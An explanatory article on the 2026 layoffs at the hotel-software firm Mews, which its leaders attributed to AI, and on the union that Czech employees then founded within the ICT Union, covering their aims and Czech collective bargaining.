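# The employees' union at Mews, founded in the Czech Republic after the 2026 layoffs

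## Who are Mews and the ICT Union, and what is a Czech workplace union?

At the end of October 2026, Czech employees of Mews, which sells hotel-management software, announced that they had founded a union. Mews had said in July that it would cut about 15 percent of its staff, and its founder, Richard Valtr, attributed the cuts to artificial intelligence. The new union is part of the ICT Union (*ICT odbory*), a Czech trade union for IT and call-centre workers. It wants a collective agreement, a binding contract between a union and an employer on pay and working conditions.

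### Mews

Mews's main product is a property management system, software that hotel staff use to manage bookings, check-ins, payments and the hotel's daily operations. Valtr, who once worked as a night receptionist, told Fortune (2026) that the idea came from a chore called the night audit. At one o'clock each night, he had to match every payment to every guest's bill by hand, which took about two hours.

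The software now reaches well beyond the front desk. One example, from SiliconANGLE's *Hotel software maker Mews nabs $300M at $2.5B valuation* (2026), is a booking form that a hotel puts on its own website, so that guests can reserve a room in four steps without the fees of an online travel agency. Guests can check themselves in at a kiosk, and other parts of the system handle restaurant tills, room prices, housekeeping and card payments. For 2025, Mews (2026) counted 42.3 million checked-in reservations, 3.2 million of them through kiosks, and 19.7 billion dollars in transactions. (That is hotels' money passing through the platform, not Mews's revenue.)

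Valtr started the company in Prague in 2012. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research site, his idea was an app that let receptionists check guests in on an iPad, for a hotel with no reception desk. He then discovered that it was almost impossible to connect anything new to the industry's existing systems. Mews took four months to build a product it could test at a hotel. The Emblem, in Prague, became the first customer in 2013 and remains one, according to Mews' *About us* page. The company had no outside investors until 2016.

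Mews later grew partly by buying other firms. It made its first acquisition in 2019 and its fourteenth, the AI data-analysis company DataChat, in 2025. It had a little over 5,000 hotel customers in 2022 and now has about 15,000 in 85 countries.

On 22 January 2026, Mews announced a $300 million investment, led by the investment firm EQT Growth, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. The valuation is the price for the whole company implied by the investors' terms, not a measure of profit or a stock market price. Mews planned to spend the money on payments, expansion abroad and, above all, AI, including agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The layoffs followed less than six months later.

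Mews had about 1,350 staff before the layoffs, according to Lee's *Mews Cuts 15% of Staff, Points to AI in Broad Restructuring* (2026), on the travel-industry site Skift, and two articles on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz: Brejlová's *Jednorožec Mews propouští*, on the layoffs, and Sedlák's *Zaměstnanci českého jednorožce založili odbory*, on the union. Cutting 15 percent of that workforce would mean slightly more than 200 jobs. However, NL Times' *Amsterdam tech company Mews cuts 15 percent of jobs to drive AI* (2026) puts the cut at around 170 jobs, which would imply a workforce of only about 1,130. The larger workforce seems more likely, since Mews itself gives a headcount of more than 1,300.

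News outlets differ on whether Mews is Czech or Dutch. Lupa calls it a Czech unicorn (a start-up worth more than a billion dollars). NL Times places it in Amsterdam, and SiliconANGLE uses the name Mews Systems BV, BV being the Dutch form of a private limited company. Mews has large offices in both countries. The union's founders set it up for Mews employees in the Czech Republic, so it does not include their colleagues in Amsterdam.

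The chief executive of Mews is Matthijs Welle, often known as Matt, though press reports also disagree about this. In July 2026 Lee called Valtr founder and CEO, while NL Times called Welle CEO. Mews lists Welle as chief executive and Valtr as founder on its company page, and Contrary Research dates the handover from Valtr to Welle to January 2017. Welle had spent nearly a decade with an international hotel group before he joined Valtr, according to EY's short profile *Matthijs Welle*. The confusion is understandable because Valtr explained the layoffs to Skift and answered Lupa's questions about the union.

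### The ICT Union

The ICT Union dates from the summer of 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the union, its founders wanted a common organisation for call-centre and IT workers, and their first collective action was a petition for better home-working arrangements.

The ICT Union is open to anyone who works with information systems or on their development, and to anyone in any job at a company that provides such services. Its list of eligible occupations ranges from programmers, testers and AI developers to help-desk technicians and call-centre operators, and also includes freelancers, interns and students. At a company like Mews, people in sales or customer support can therefore join, as well as engineers.

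The case for organising IT workers by sector instead of firm by firm is that they change employers often, and many are contractors (*OSVČ* in Czech), self-employed people who invoice a company instead of being on its payroll. They can stay in a sector-wide union when they change jobs, as the ICT Union's *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains. The sector also employs many foreigners. The union considers them easier to exploit because of language barriers and unfamiliar labour law, so it holds its monthly online meetings in Czech and English.

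Membership is cheap by industry standards. People who earn 48,860 crowns or more a month before tax pay at least 340 crowns, while those who earn less than half that income can pay as little as 34. Nobody has to pay more than 680. The fees go towards organisers, lawyers, leaflets and events. Members don't have to tell their employer they have joined.

The ICT Union belongs to OSPPP, the union of banking and insurance workers. It joined because it was young and wanted ties to the rest of the labour movement. OSPPP belongs to ČMKOS, the Czech-Moravian Confederation of Trade Unions. Through OSPPP, the ICT Union is also linked to UNI Global Union, an international federation.

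The ICT Union has unions at individual employers. Sedlák puts the number of firms at nine. Besides Mews, which would be the ninth, Sedlák names SUSE, Infosys, DHL ITS, Microsoft, Red Hat, Moravia IT, Expedia and Vendavo. Vlková (2026), in *Chcete lepší důkaz paniky mezi ajťáky kvůli AI?*, an article for the business daily *Hospodářské noviny* (HN), also counts nine technology firms, with Mews as the newest. Her total therefore seems to cover only the ICT Union's own branches, and other unions may well have members in other Czech technology companies.

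The ICT Union is unrelated to ICT Unie, an association of companies that calls itself ICT UNION on its English website. ICT Unie lists Microsoft's Czech subsidiary as a member, and the subsidiary's workforce has a branch of the ICT Union.

### How the pieces fit together

A workplace union represents the employees of one employer and deals with that employer directly. A sectoral union such as the ICT Union takes members from across an industry, whether or not their workplace has a union. For example, a tester at a software company without a union can join the ICT Union on her own, go to its meetings and consult its labour lawyer. If enough of her colleagues want a say in how the company treats them, they can found a workplace union within the ICT Union, with support from its organisers and training. Many members never do this, and the ICT Union does not expect all of them to.

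A workplace union usually wants a collective agreement, which applies on top of employees' individual contracts and the minimum conditions the law sets for everybody. The agreement can improve on the legal minimum, for instance with more holiday or higher severance pay (the money an employer owes to people whose jobs it abolishes). It also covers employees who never joined the union.

Czech collective agreements are either company agreements, which apply to one employer, or higher-level agreements, which a sectoral union signs with an association of employers and which apply to many firms. *Analýza o rozsahu a obsahu kolektivního vyjednávání na podnikové úrovni* (2025), the annual survey by the ČMKOS confederation, counted 15 higher-level agreements among the confederation's member unions for 2025 and analysed 1,239 company agreements from the business sector. The Mews employees want a company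 agreement, like those the ICT Union's branches at Moravia IT and Microsoft have already signed.

In the survey, three quarters of the company agreements provide for wage growth. Extra holiday (most often one additional week) appears in 89 percent, a contribution to pension savings in 71 percent and shorter working hours in 60 percent. In addition, 32 percent require the employer to tell the union more than the Labour Code does, and a quarter require it to consult the union on more matters. These last two clauses are close to what the Mews union wants, which is to hear about reorganisations before management decides on them.

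ČMKOS also reports that the median employee in a firm with a collective agreement earns 8,555 crowns a month more than the median employee without one and works 4.4 fewer hours a month. The confederation credits the agreements with the higher pay. That may be partly right, but the pay difference is unadjusted, and firms with agreements could easily differ from the rest in size or industry. It therefore doesn't show how large a raise programmers at Mews could expect.

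More than one union can operate at the same employer. This has been a weak point of the Czech system because all the unions had to agree on a common approach to bargaining, or there was no agreement for anyone. WageIndicator, a site on pay and labour law, describes an amendment meant to break such deadlocks by giving the lead to the union with the most members among the employees. In the ČMKOS survey, 76 percent of company agreements come from employers with a single union, where this problem does not arise.

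Few Czech employees belong to a union. The OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* places Czechia among the countries with low membership. It reports that membership in Central and Eastern Europe collapsed after the end of central planning and has settled at about 10 percent of employees. That is a reasonable estimate for Czechia, though it is a regional figure and not a Czech count. The average across the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, was 15 percent in 2023/24, half the 1985 level.

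Membership understates the reach of unions, however, because collective agreements also cover non-members. Across the OECD, about a third of employees work under a collective agreement, more than twice the share who belong to a union. A small union can set terms for a large workforce if the employer signs. Contractors may join the ICT Union, but they are in a weaker position because collective agreements cover employees. Vlková notes that self-employed status has so far held back Czech couriers and taxi drivers seeking better conditions from the platforms they work for.

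IT looks like an unpromising industry for a union even by Czech standards, partly because pay is high. Information and communication was the country's best-paid industry in 2024, with an average gross wage of 83,194 crowns a month against 46,165 across the economy, according to official statistics cited by ČMKOS. Writing from inside the ICT Union in *Microsoft ukázal, že kolektivní vyjednávání funguje všude*, Müllerová (2026) says that people in the sector often work apart, that many have never met their colleagues in person, and that there is no tradition of organising to build on.

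### Timeline

- 22 January 2026: Mews announced the investment of 300 million dollars.
- 7 July 2026: Mews announced that it would cut about 15 percent of its staff.
- End of October 2026: Czech employees announced their union and asked for talks with management.
- 9 November 2026: HN published Vlková's article, whose headline presents unions of well-paid programmers as proof of panic over AI. On HN's information, she wrote, more would follow.
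- 7 December 2026: HN returned to the subject with an article by Matějková (2026), *Propouštění ve velkých technologických korporacích dopadá i na české „ajťáky“*, on how layoffs at large technology companies are reaching Czech IT workers, who have begun to unionise. Her examples include the German software company SAP, which plans to shed at least 10,000 people, and the Estonian firm Pipedrive, which is closing its Prague office.

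## Why did Mews cut 15 percent of its staff, and was AI the reason?

Mews's leaders say that AI has changed how people make software, so the company no longer needs some of its old jobs. AI was probably a real reason for the layoffs, though Mews was also betting on what AI would soon be able to do. The company had other reasons to cut staff, too. It had bought fourteen firms, some with products that overlapped with its own, and investors had turned sharply against software companies a few months earlier. Mews has not released the figures that would show how much each reason mattered.

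### The announcement

Valtr announced the cuts in a LinkedIn post on the morning of Tuesday, 7 July 2026, and Welle shared the same text. A company spokesperson told Hotel Dive, a hotel trade site, that the affected employees also found out that day. The spokesperson called the cuts a "proactive decision" and Mews's largest restructuring since the pandemic.

Valtr wrote in the post that Mews was in a very strong position and growing fast, and that this was why it should act now, before its market had changed for good.

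It is unclear exactly how many people lost their jobs, but the safest estimate is 170 to 200. The lower figure appears in NL Times, on the travel-technology site PhocusWire, and in Nieuws.nl's *Mews schrapt 15% banen door AI-focus* (2026), a report from the Dutch news agency ANP. However, 170 people would be only 12.6 percent of the reported workforce, not 15. Mews may have left some group, such as contractors, out of one of the counts, but this is a guess.

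Mews also kept hiring. When it announced the cuts, its website listed 36 vacancies, including jobs in sales, customer support, engineering and financial technology. If it filled them all with outside candidates, its workforce would shrink by roughly 135 to 165 people.

There is no public figure for how many of the lost jobs were in the Czech Republic. A spokesperson said the cuts affected all teams and countries, and NL Times reported that the number of Dutch jobs was not yet known either. The Czech figure matters to the union because Czech law gives employers extra duties in a collective dismissal, defined as redundancies above a set number within a set period.

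Josef Starýchfojtů, who heads product and technology at Mews, told Brejlová that the cuts largely spared customer-facing jobs, and the spokesperson told the trade press the same. Adam Vesecký gave the most detailed account of who did leave in a post on LinkedIn. e15's *Český hotelový jednorožec Mews propouští. Lidskou sílu má masivně nahradit AI* reports that he had access to an internal company document. He said that the cuts mainly affected managers and a good number of senior developers, that at least one staff engineer (a technical rank above senior developer) had left, and that Mews had dissolved its community management team. This is one person's reading of a document that the public can't see, but it is the best evidence available on which jobs disappeared, which matters for the argument about AI.

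### How Mews explained the cuts

Valtr's LinkedIn post is mostly about hotels. He wrote that they spend many times more on services such as finance, pricing, purchasing and communication with guests than on software. He said AI can now do much of the work of carrying out these tasks, and Mews wants to build the system that does it. He argued that Mews has to become "AI-native" (organised around AI) itself to help hotels do the same.

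This is a reason to make a different product, but it doesn't explain why making that product should take fewer people. The Czech outlet e15 reported that Valtr would replace people in "executive positions" with AI on a massive scale, apparently misunderstanding "execution layer", which became *exekutivní část* in Czech. Valtr was writing about tasks that hotels pay for, not about executives at Mews.

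He gave the argument about jobs in an interview with Lee for Skift on the same day. For years, Mews had split its work between teams of specialists, who passed each project from one to the next. If hotels wanted guests to be able to split a bill at the check-in kiosk, a product manager would find out what the hotels needed and write it down, a designer would draw the screens, and engineers would write the code. Each had to wait for the one before, and if the engineers found a problem, the project could go back to the start.

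Valtr argued that AI lets one person or team carry work from beginning to end, without handoffs between design, product management and engineering, and that it automates some tasks, such as fixing bugs. In his view, Mews therefore needs fewer specialists and fewer people to coordinate them. He said the cuts affected roles "built for an era that is ceasing to exist" and had nothing to do with individual performance.

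By July, Mews had been preparing for this for at least six months by training its staff and pushing them to use AI. It expected them to build their own agents and to treat AI skills as basic, like knowing Excel.

Valtr went further in November, a few days after the union's announcement. The headline of his interview with HN, Charvát (2026), in *Ze tří pozic je dnes jedna*, is that three positions are now one. Mews has adopted the slogan "Everyone is a Builder", he said, and no longer needs people who only prepare materials or part of a task so that somebody else can do good work. He also said that 2026 was the first year in which AI had really started to work. (Before the interview he made the coffee himself, and joked that in the age of AI he didn't need anyone to look after him at work.)

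Welle emphasised speed. In an interview after the layoffs for PhocusWire's *CEO Spotlight*, he said that Mews had wanted to let its teams do exciting things with AI, but the teams kept getting stuck because they felt they needed a meeting first. The reorganisation created a new role, the "product builder". Starýchfojtů told Brejlová that Mews had reviewed from scratch how people work in an AI-native world. He stressed that building an AI-native company takes real investment in infrastructure and different skills.

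These explanations are different but compatible. If each employee can do more, as Valtr says, the company can manage with fewer. If the problem was too many meetings, a company could have that problem without AI and fix it by removing a layer of managers. If Mews needs different skills, it will replace some of the people who left with other people rather than software. The 36 vacancies fit that last explanation.

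Valtr's slogan also can't be literally true of the whole company. If three positions had become one everywhere, Mews would need only a third of its staff, but it kept 85 percent. Either the merging of jobs applies to a small part of the workforce, or most of it was still to come in July. Valtr's comments to Skift suggest the second. He said Mews was looking at where it needed to be "in a few years time" and trying to speed up the change.

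### Can fewer people do the same work with AI?

To get the same amount done with 15 percent fewer people, each remaining person at Mews has to do only about 18 percent more (1 divided by 0.85 is 1.18). For developers, that gain is easy to believe, because AI agents can now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Research on programmers in 2026 mostly supports this, with some important reservations.

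The closest parallel is a company that ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers there. By the company's own measure, merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the product) per engineer rose to 2.31 times the earlier level. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to AI. Part of the analysis compares the same developers before and after they adopted AI tools. In one version, which includes months when a developer merged nothing, adoption alone raised output by about 27 percent. Output then kept rising as people used the tools more, although He and colleagues treat that as an association. Much of the total increase came in early 2026, when output rose across the whole organisation. New AI models reached everyone at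 the same time, so the researchers can't separate the models' effect from anything else that changed in those months.

Even the cautious estimate of 27 percent is more than the 18 percent Mews would need. The finding that gains grow with use also makes it plausible that a company could see real results after six months of training its staff.

The first of two catches is cost. While pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times, the company's spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold, so spending per developer must have risen more than 17 times. Even that is an underestimate, because it leaves out one of the tools, Cursor, and the time engineers spent reviewing code. Given this increase, the real investment in infrastructure that Starýchfojtů mentioned may have come partly from the payroll. In that case, people would have lost their jobs because of what the company spent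 on AI, whether or not AI could do their work.

The other catch is that developers can write more code without releasing proportionally more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how developers' use of AI coding tools relates to the changes they save, the projects they work on and the versions they release. According to MIT Sloan's article on the study, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not increase to match. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI-written software, also reports the study's finding that new applications have multiplied on software marketplaces without a corresponding rise in total use.

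Thirty percent more releases would still let Mews keep up its old pace with 15 percent fewer developers. But Mews didn't only lay off developers, and the studies don't cover managers or community teams. Charvát also says Mews is growing by tens of percent a year, so it presumably wants to release much more software than before.

*The Customer Is the Builder* cites research by Song and colleagues (2026) on open-source projects whose contributors used an AI assistant. The projects received more contributions but also needed more coordination, which is the opposite of what Valtr expects in his point about handoffs. This isn't a decisive objection, because open-source projects depend on loosely connected contributors, and nobody can merge three of their jobs into one as an employer can. But if each builder produces more, somebody has to make sure the new pieces fit together, and Mews seems to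 have dismissed a number of the managers and senior developers who would normally do that.

None of this research can explain why Mews chose to have fewer people instead of more software. The company in the study by He and colleagues asked for twice the output. Valtr had argued for something similar a month before the layoffs, at a conference covered in *Why Hotel AI Keeps Cutting Costs Instead of Making Money* (Lee, 2026). He thought the travel industry's year of talk about AI as a way to cut costs was wrong for hotels, which should use technology to free receptionists from administration so that they could sell experiences and win guests' loyalty. In fairness to Valtr, Mews largely spared its own customer-facing staff. For the rest of the staff, AI may have made the cuts possible, but it didn't require them, and management chose to make them.

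### Other reasons to cut jobs

Mews does not seem to have been short of money. It had raised 300 million dollars in January, and Starýchfojtů said that the decision was not a reaction to financial pressure. The internet company Cloudflare also cited AI when it cut 20 percent of its workforce after reporting record revenue, according to Angelo (2026), in *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce*. But a growing company with money in the bank can still be unprofitable or want to spend less. Mews had at least three possible reasons for the cuts besides staff productivity.

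Mews has bought a series of companies, and some redundancies would be normal after that, with or without AI. In 2025, for example, it bought Clarity Hospitality Software Solutions, which makes property and event management software. Welle told PhocusWire that Mews builds the add-on products it acquires into its own system, and gradually shuts down acquired property management systems, which compete with its main product. Hotels want a single supplier for everything, he said, so there is little point in keeping several systems running. Each system needs people to maintain it and plan its future, and much of that work ends when the system is shut down. However, no public evidence ties particular job losses in July to an acquisition, and Mews has not given acquisitions as a reason for the cuts.

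Eleven days after Mews announced its new valuation in January, the AI company Anthropic released a plug-in that helps with legal work such as reviewing contracts. Within a day, a sell-off had cut the value of technology stocks by 285 billion dollars, according to Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*. Mews sells SaaS, or software as a service, which customers pay for by subscription and use over the internet. Forrester's *SaaS As We Know It Is Dead* puts the losses of software companies at more than a trillion dollars in a week. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?* gives a slightly lower total and attributes the losses to an article by Citrini Research, which predicted that AI would devour the software industry.

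Mews is not on the stock market, so it had no share price to fall. But its investors had just bought in at a price set in a more optimistic time, and they had good reason to ask whether AI would help Mews or ruin it. Visibly reorganising the company around AI was one possible way to answer them. That answer would matter even more if Mews planned to sell shares to the public, as e15's *Český filozof vybudoval firmu za 52 miliard* may imply with a headline that describes Valtr as heading for Wall Street. Welle says that the layoffs and the January funding are unrelated. That may be true of the funding round itself, but what investors expected afterwards could still have played a part.

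The fears Forrester lists include start-ups using AI to reproduce the features of complicated software, AI agents preferring other suppliers, and per-user pricing no longer working. Lupa ran an article on this "SaaSpokalypsa" under the headline *Co firmy vyvíjely roky, může někdo okopírovat za pár hodin* ("What firms spent years developing, someone can copy in a few hours").

Welle has made much the same point about acquisitions. He told PhocusWire that Mews is now less interested in buying companies for their products, because its product builders can develop something similar more quickly and cheaply. A product that would once have cost millions is no longer worth the price. If he is right, others can also copy parts of Mews.

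In October 2026, developers who say they lost their jobs to AI started OccupySaaS, a project that uses AI agents to rebuild well-known subscription software and give it away. It began with the login service Auth0 and the sales software Salesforce. *OccupySaaS baut Auth0 und Salesforce nach* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that a single account made about 1,200 of the nearly 1,300 changes to the Auth0 copy, so that copy is mostly the work of one person with agents. A more ordinary example of building software with AI comes from Blaze, a young custom software company in the Czech city of Ostrava. Its customers now build about 80 percent of an application themselves with AI before they pay Blaze for its part, according to Sedlák's *Většinu aplikace už si zákazníci díky AI vytvoří sami*.

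Mews would be harder to copy than a login service. A rival would need more than the code, such as the European payment licence that Sedlák mentions among Mews's recent successes, and a hotel that switched would have to move its bookings and payments and retrain its staff. INSEAD Knowledge notes that the gloomiest predictions for SaaS assume a world without friction. Competition is therefore more likely to push down Mews's prices than to cause a sudden loss of customers. That would still be a reason to cut costs early, and AI would be behind it because it increased competition, not because it replaced anyone at Mews.

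### Is AI a cover story?

Koutský argues in *Propouštění kvůli AI je mnohdy clona*, an opinion article on Lupa, that companies often blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. When borrowing was cheap during the pandemic, technology companies hired far more people than they needed, partly to keep them away from competitors and partly to impress investors with their growth. Then interest rates rose and investors wanted profits. Koutský says a manager who admits to overhiring will see the share price fall, but can look modern by announcing a reorganisation around AI instead.

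His main evidence is that the largest wave of technology layoffs came in the first quarter of 2023, when almost 170,000 people lost their jobs and few large companies had adopted generative AI. This shows that technology companies can make mass layoffs without AI, but not that they are hiding something in 2026, when the technology is far better. The theory also doesn't fit Mews very well. Hotels were among the businesses that the pandemic hit hardest, and Mews's last restructuring on this scale dates from that period. Mews may have hired too fast afterwards, but there is no public evidence either way.

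Koutský accepts that AI replaces some work, such as that of call centres and junior programmers with clearly defined tasks. He says that when AI really does shrink teams, companies usually lose entry-level staff and people who have spent years in the same job without progressing. If Vesecký is right that the Mews layoffs mainly affected managers and experienced developers and largely spared customer support, they don't fit this pattern, which casts doubt on AI as the reason.

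However, the test may not suit the Mews case. Valtr argued that AI removes the need to pass work between people, not that it answers the phone or does a junior's coding. If he is right, managers are the people one would expect to go. The layoffs of senior developers are harder to explain, because an experienced programmer ought to be well placed to become a "builder" who looks after a feature from beginning to end. But senior developers also tend to be expensive, so they are an obvious choice for a company that wants to save money. Some of them may not have wanted to work in the new way, or may have worked on products that Mews was closing.

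Companies can also choose whether to mention AI at all. *Twee van de vijf techreuzen koppelt ontslag direct aan ai* (van der Beek, 2026) compared the year's five largest technology layoffs, at Oracle, Amazon, Cognizant, Meta and Microsoft, and found that only two of the companies had linked theirs directly to AI. Mews had a particular incentive to make that link because it sells AI to hotels, so saying that AI has transformed the company also advertises its products. Valtr's post made that connection openly. The explanation could still be true, but on its own it is weak evidence that AI was the reason for the layoffs.

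The size of the cut is also weak evidence of whether AI was the reason. A round 15 percent, spread over every team and country, could be a savings target that managers had to meet. Cuts based on a careful count of the jobs AI had made unnecessary would probably have been large in some teams and absent in others. But "all teams" may include some that lost one person and others that lost half, and 15 percent may be a rounded total.

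AI seems unlikely to have been purely a pretext for the cuts. Mews spent months training people to use AI beforehand, it created new roles for the new way of working, and its leaders gave roughly the same explanation from July to November. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that AI had already made about 200 jobs obsolete by July.

### What Mews would have to publish

Mews could settle most of this with information it presumably has. The table lists the most useful items and how each would look under the two main explanations.

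| Information | If AI had taken over the work | If other reasons mattered more |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses by role, country and product | Most were in teams that already relied heavily on agents | Many were on acquired products due to close, or among the best-paid staff whatever their work |
| Who does the work now | Agents and product builders do most of it | Nobody does it, or the remaining staff work longer hours |
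| Finished features, bugs and outages per employee, with spending on AI | Output per person rose before July and quality held up | Output rose only later, or not at all |
| Hiring since July | Few vacancies for the old roles | Mews hires for the same roles again, perhaps in cheaper countries |
| Budgets and plans from before July | Managers first worked out which tasks AI could do | Managers first set a savings target |

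The second and last rows matter most. Output figures alone could mislead, since the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang shows that coding activity can rise a lot without a similar rise in finished products. Employees could partly answer the second row, because they know who took over their former colleagues' tasks. Management has the plans from before July. If Mews sells shares in the United States, it will have to publish audited accounts and describe its workforce, which would at least show whether the company was losing money when it made the cuts and how many people it has hired since.

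## What did the Mews employees found, and what do they want?

Mews employees founded a union for the company's staff in the Czech Republic. They want a collective agreement, and they want to hear about changes at work early enough to influence them. The July layoffs probably helped prompt the union's founding. There is less evidence that fear of AI did, since none of the aims the press has reported concerns AI.

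### The announcement

On 26 October 2026, the ICT Union made the first public announcement that Czech-based employees of Mews had formed a workplace union. In a short notice on its *Statements* page, it described the Czech Republic as one of Mews's biggest employee bases and promised to keep supporting the employees. Three days later, Lupa published Sedlák's article, which is the fullest account because it quotes the founders, lists their aims and includes a reply from Valtr.

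The founders told Lupa that the union runs and funds itself independently of the employer. They said this makes it a safe place to talk openly about what troubles them and work together for the conditions they want.

If a company gives its staff a forum or a regular question session with the founder, it picks the agenda and can stop holding the meetings. A union funded by its members' fees doesn't depend on management in this way.

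The phrase about a safe place may be ordinary union language, or it may mean that some people at Mews were afraid to criticise the reorganisation in front of their managers. In a 2024 petition on its *Events* page, the ICT Union complained that it sometimes meets "intimidation and lack of cooperation" from employers in the sector, but nobody has publicly accused Mews of either.

### The aims, one by one

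Sedlák's article contains six aims. The union needs management's cooperation for four of them and can start on the other two alone.

The union's most ambitious aim is a **binding collective agreement**. Mews can generally change a benefit that exists only as company policy, but it would have to keep providing a benefit set out in the agreement for as long as the agreement lasts.

The ICT Union's notice wished the Mews employees well in "maintaining their working conditions and benefits", which suggests that they already have some worth protecting. Flexible working could be one. In *Mews*, its profile on the Czech job site StartupJobs, the company advertises that it ranked second in a contest for the most flexible company in the world. An agreement could make that flexibility a right, but this is only an illustration because the union has not published a draft agreement.

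An agreement could also take months to negotiate. Talks at Microsoft's Czech subsidiary lasted nine months, according to Müllerová. At that pace, if the Mews union presented a draft in January 2027, the two sides would sign in about October.

The union wants to share experiences, concerns and ideas with the company's leaders. This is less demanding than bargaining, and Mews could formally meet this aim with one friendly meeting a year. To be worth much, the talks would need fixed dates, a company representative with the power to make decisions, and a deadline for answers. The ICT Union reported in August that the Microsoft agreement includes rules of this kind, with clearer deadlines for communication between management and the union.

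The founders want a support community across teams, especially for times of change. After a reorganisation, a customer support agent may not know whether engineers were given the same new duties or the same offer to leave. If employees compare what they were told, they can tell whether it is general policy or a manager's improvisation.

The ICT Union has some experience advising employees during job losses. In 2025 the American parent of the recruitment company Monster became insolvent, and employees of its Czech subsidiary risked losing their final wages and severance pay. The union there held a series of meetings to explain their options, such as claiming from the state guarantee fund or ending their contracts immediately. Mews is in nothing like that position, but its employees could use similar help if there were more layoffs.

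Mews made its July cuts in every country where it has staff, so the union would learn more about them through contact with colleagues abroad. Employees in Prague and Amsterdam could compare what managers told them, how the company chose who would leave, and what it paid those who left. The Czech union can't bargain for the Dutch staff, but it could point to any better terms in the Netherlands when it asks for the same at home.

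Contact can also include public support. In April 2026, European unions at the software company Red Hat protested when the company dismissed its engineering team in China. They said the company had cut off the engineers' access to its systems at 10 a.m. Chinese time, while their colleagues in Europe were asleep.

The founders want to be heard before management makes decisions about people. The biggest change at Mews would be the timing. In July the affected employees learned of the cuts on the day the company announced them, when there was nothing left to discuss except the terms of leaving. If the union had heard a month earlier, it could have proposed retraining people as product builders, for example, or asking for volunteers first. Management could still have said no, since the founders aren't asking for a veto.

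It is unclear what counts as a decision about people. A plan to cut jobs does, but a decision to give every team AI agents may also determine whose job disappears a year later, even though it looks like a choice of software. If Mews consults the union only when it is planning job cuts, the union will usually be too late. The company's demand that all its staff learn to use AI raises the same question, because it changes what their jobs require without dismissing anyone.

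The union wants to receive information about layoffs, reorganisations and changed conditions, and to be able to comment on it. Some of this is already a legal right. The ICT Union's *Workplaces* page tells prospective members that workplace unions are entitled to information and consultation about layoffs, new job openings and changes to departments. A general statement such as "We are reorganising product development" would be less useful to the union than a list of the roles affected, the reasons for choosing them and a plan for who will take over the work.

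The founders' public list is moderate, and most of it is about how Mews makes decisions. They did not ask the company to rehire the people it laid off or to limit the use of AI, and they named no figure for pay or severance. They may still raise any of these in bargaining, since a collective agreement can cover many subjects.

### Valtr's reply

Valtr told Sedlák that Mews had always kept to its principle of letting people speak up openly. He said he knew that some colleagues in the Czech Republic had founded a union and believed it would lead to even better understanding and cooperation. He added that he was looking forward to their "thoughtful proposals" for improving Mews.

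Valtr's answer is friendlier than some that unions get. In August 2026 the ICT Union accused the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, of refusing to recognise its employees' union and campaigning against it. Valtr did neither, and he didn't question the union's right to exist or suggest that outsiders were behind it.

He also promised very little. He did not say whether Mews would negotiate or sign a collective agreement, when talks might start, or who would lead them for the company. Mews is free to reject proposals for improving the company, whereas the union wants a contract. Even the cooperation is partly required by law, because Czech employers must deal with the unions that operate in their workplaces, as the labour ministry (MPSV) explains in *XIV. Spolupráce s odborovou organizací*.

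Valtr may well be sincere about openness, and Mews also tells job applicants that its culture is built on an "open environment". But even if the company was as open as he says, its employees could still have had good reasons to organise, because the freedom to speak up doesn't do the same job as a union. An engineer who thinks a reorganisation is a mistake can tell Valtr so, but she has to hope it won't count against her in the next round of cuts. She also speaks only for herself and can't sign an agreement that covers everyone else.

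Valtr welcomed the union, and a few days later he spoke in an interview with HN about merging three positions into one. Employees who wanted to know whether the reorganisation was over probably learned more from the interview than from his welcome.

### Did the layoffs lead to the union?

Sedlák writes that the employees founded the union shortly after Mews announced the layoffs. The announcements of the layoffs and the union were 111 days apart, or almost four months. That is not very short, but organising a workplace takes time, so the gap doesn't count against a connection between the two.

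The ICT Union advises people to start by talking to colleagues they trust, one at a time or over lunch or an evening beer. They should contact the union's organisers only after at least three colleagues have committed to recruiting others. At the IT services company Infosys, whose Czech employees announced their union in 2024, a representative said that they had worked on it "for a long time". If the Mews employees started in July, late October was a reasonable time to finish. They could also have started before the layoffs, and the cuts may then have helped them recruit. No one has published the date of the first meeting or of the founding.

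The press links the union to the layoffs more firmly than the founders do. Lupa's headline says the employees were reacting "also" (*i* in Czech) to layoffs caused by AI, which allows for other motives. Vlková writes simply that they reacted to the layoffs. In the quotes Sedlák includes, the founders say they want information about layoffs in general, but they don't mention the July cuts.

Unlike the ICT Union's notices about Pipedrive and Expedia, the opening of its Mews notice does not link the employees' organising to layoffs. On 8 November the ICT Union announced a union at Pipedrive and said the Czech employees had organised in response to layoffs there. When employees of the travel company Expedia joined in 2024, recent layoffs had "left a bitter taste in their mouths", according to one statement.

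The omission of the layoffs may not be evidence of anything about Mews, because ICT Union seems to have reused a standard text. The sentence wishing the Mews employees well also appears, almost word for word, in ICT Union's *SUSE workers announced union in their workplace* (2026), about the software company SUSE.

The SUSE union's committee wrote that conditions there might be good but "good conditions do not maintain themselves", and that workers facing an uncertain future needed to support one another and take part in decisions. These aims are much the same as those at Mews, though the SUSE announcement does not mention layoffs. Most of the Mews list could therefore have come from an IT workplace where nobody had lost a job. Even the demand for information about layoffs is standard for a Czech workplace union.

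Still, the layoffs probably played a part. The company had just dismissed about one in seven of its staff, and the union's founders stressed support in times of change and a say before decisions about people. Most likely, the cuts made a general wish for more say urgent. It is unclear whether employees would have founded a union without them.

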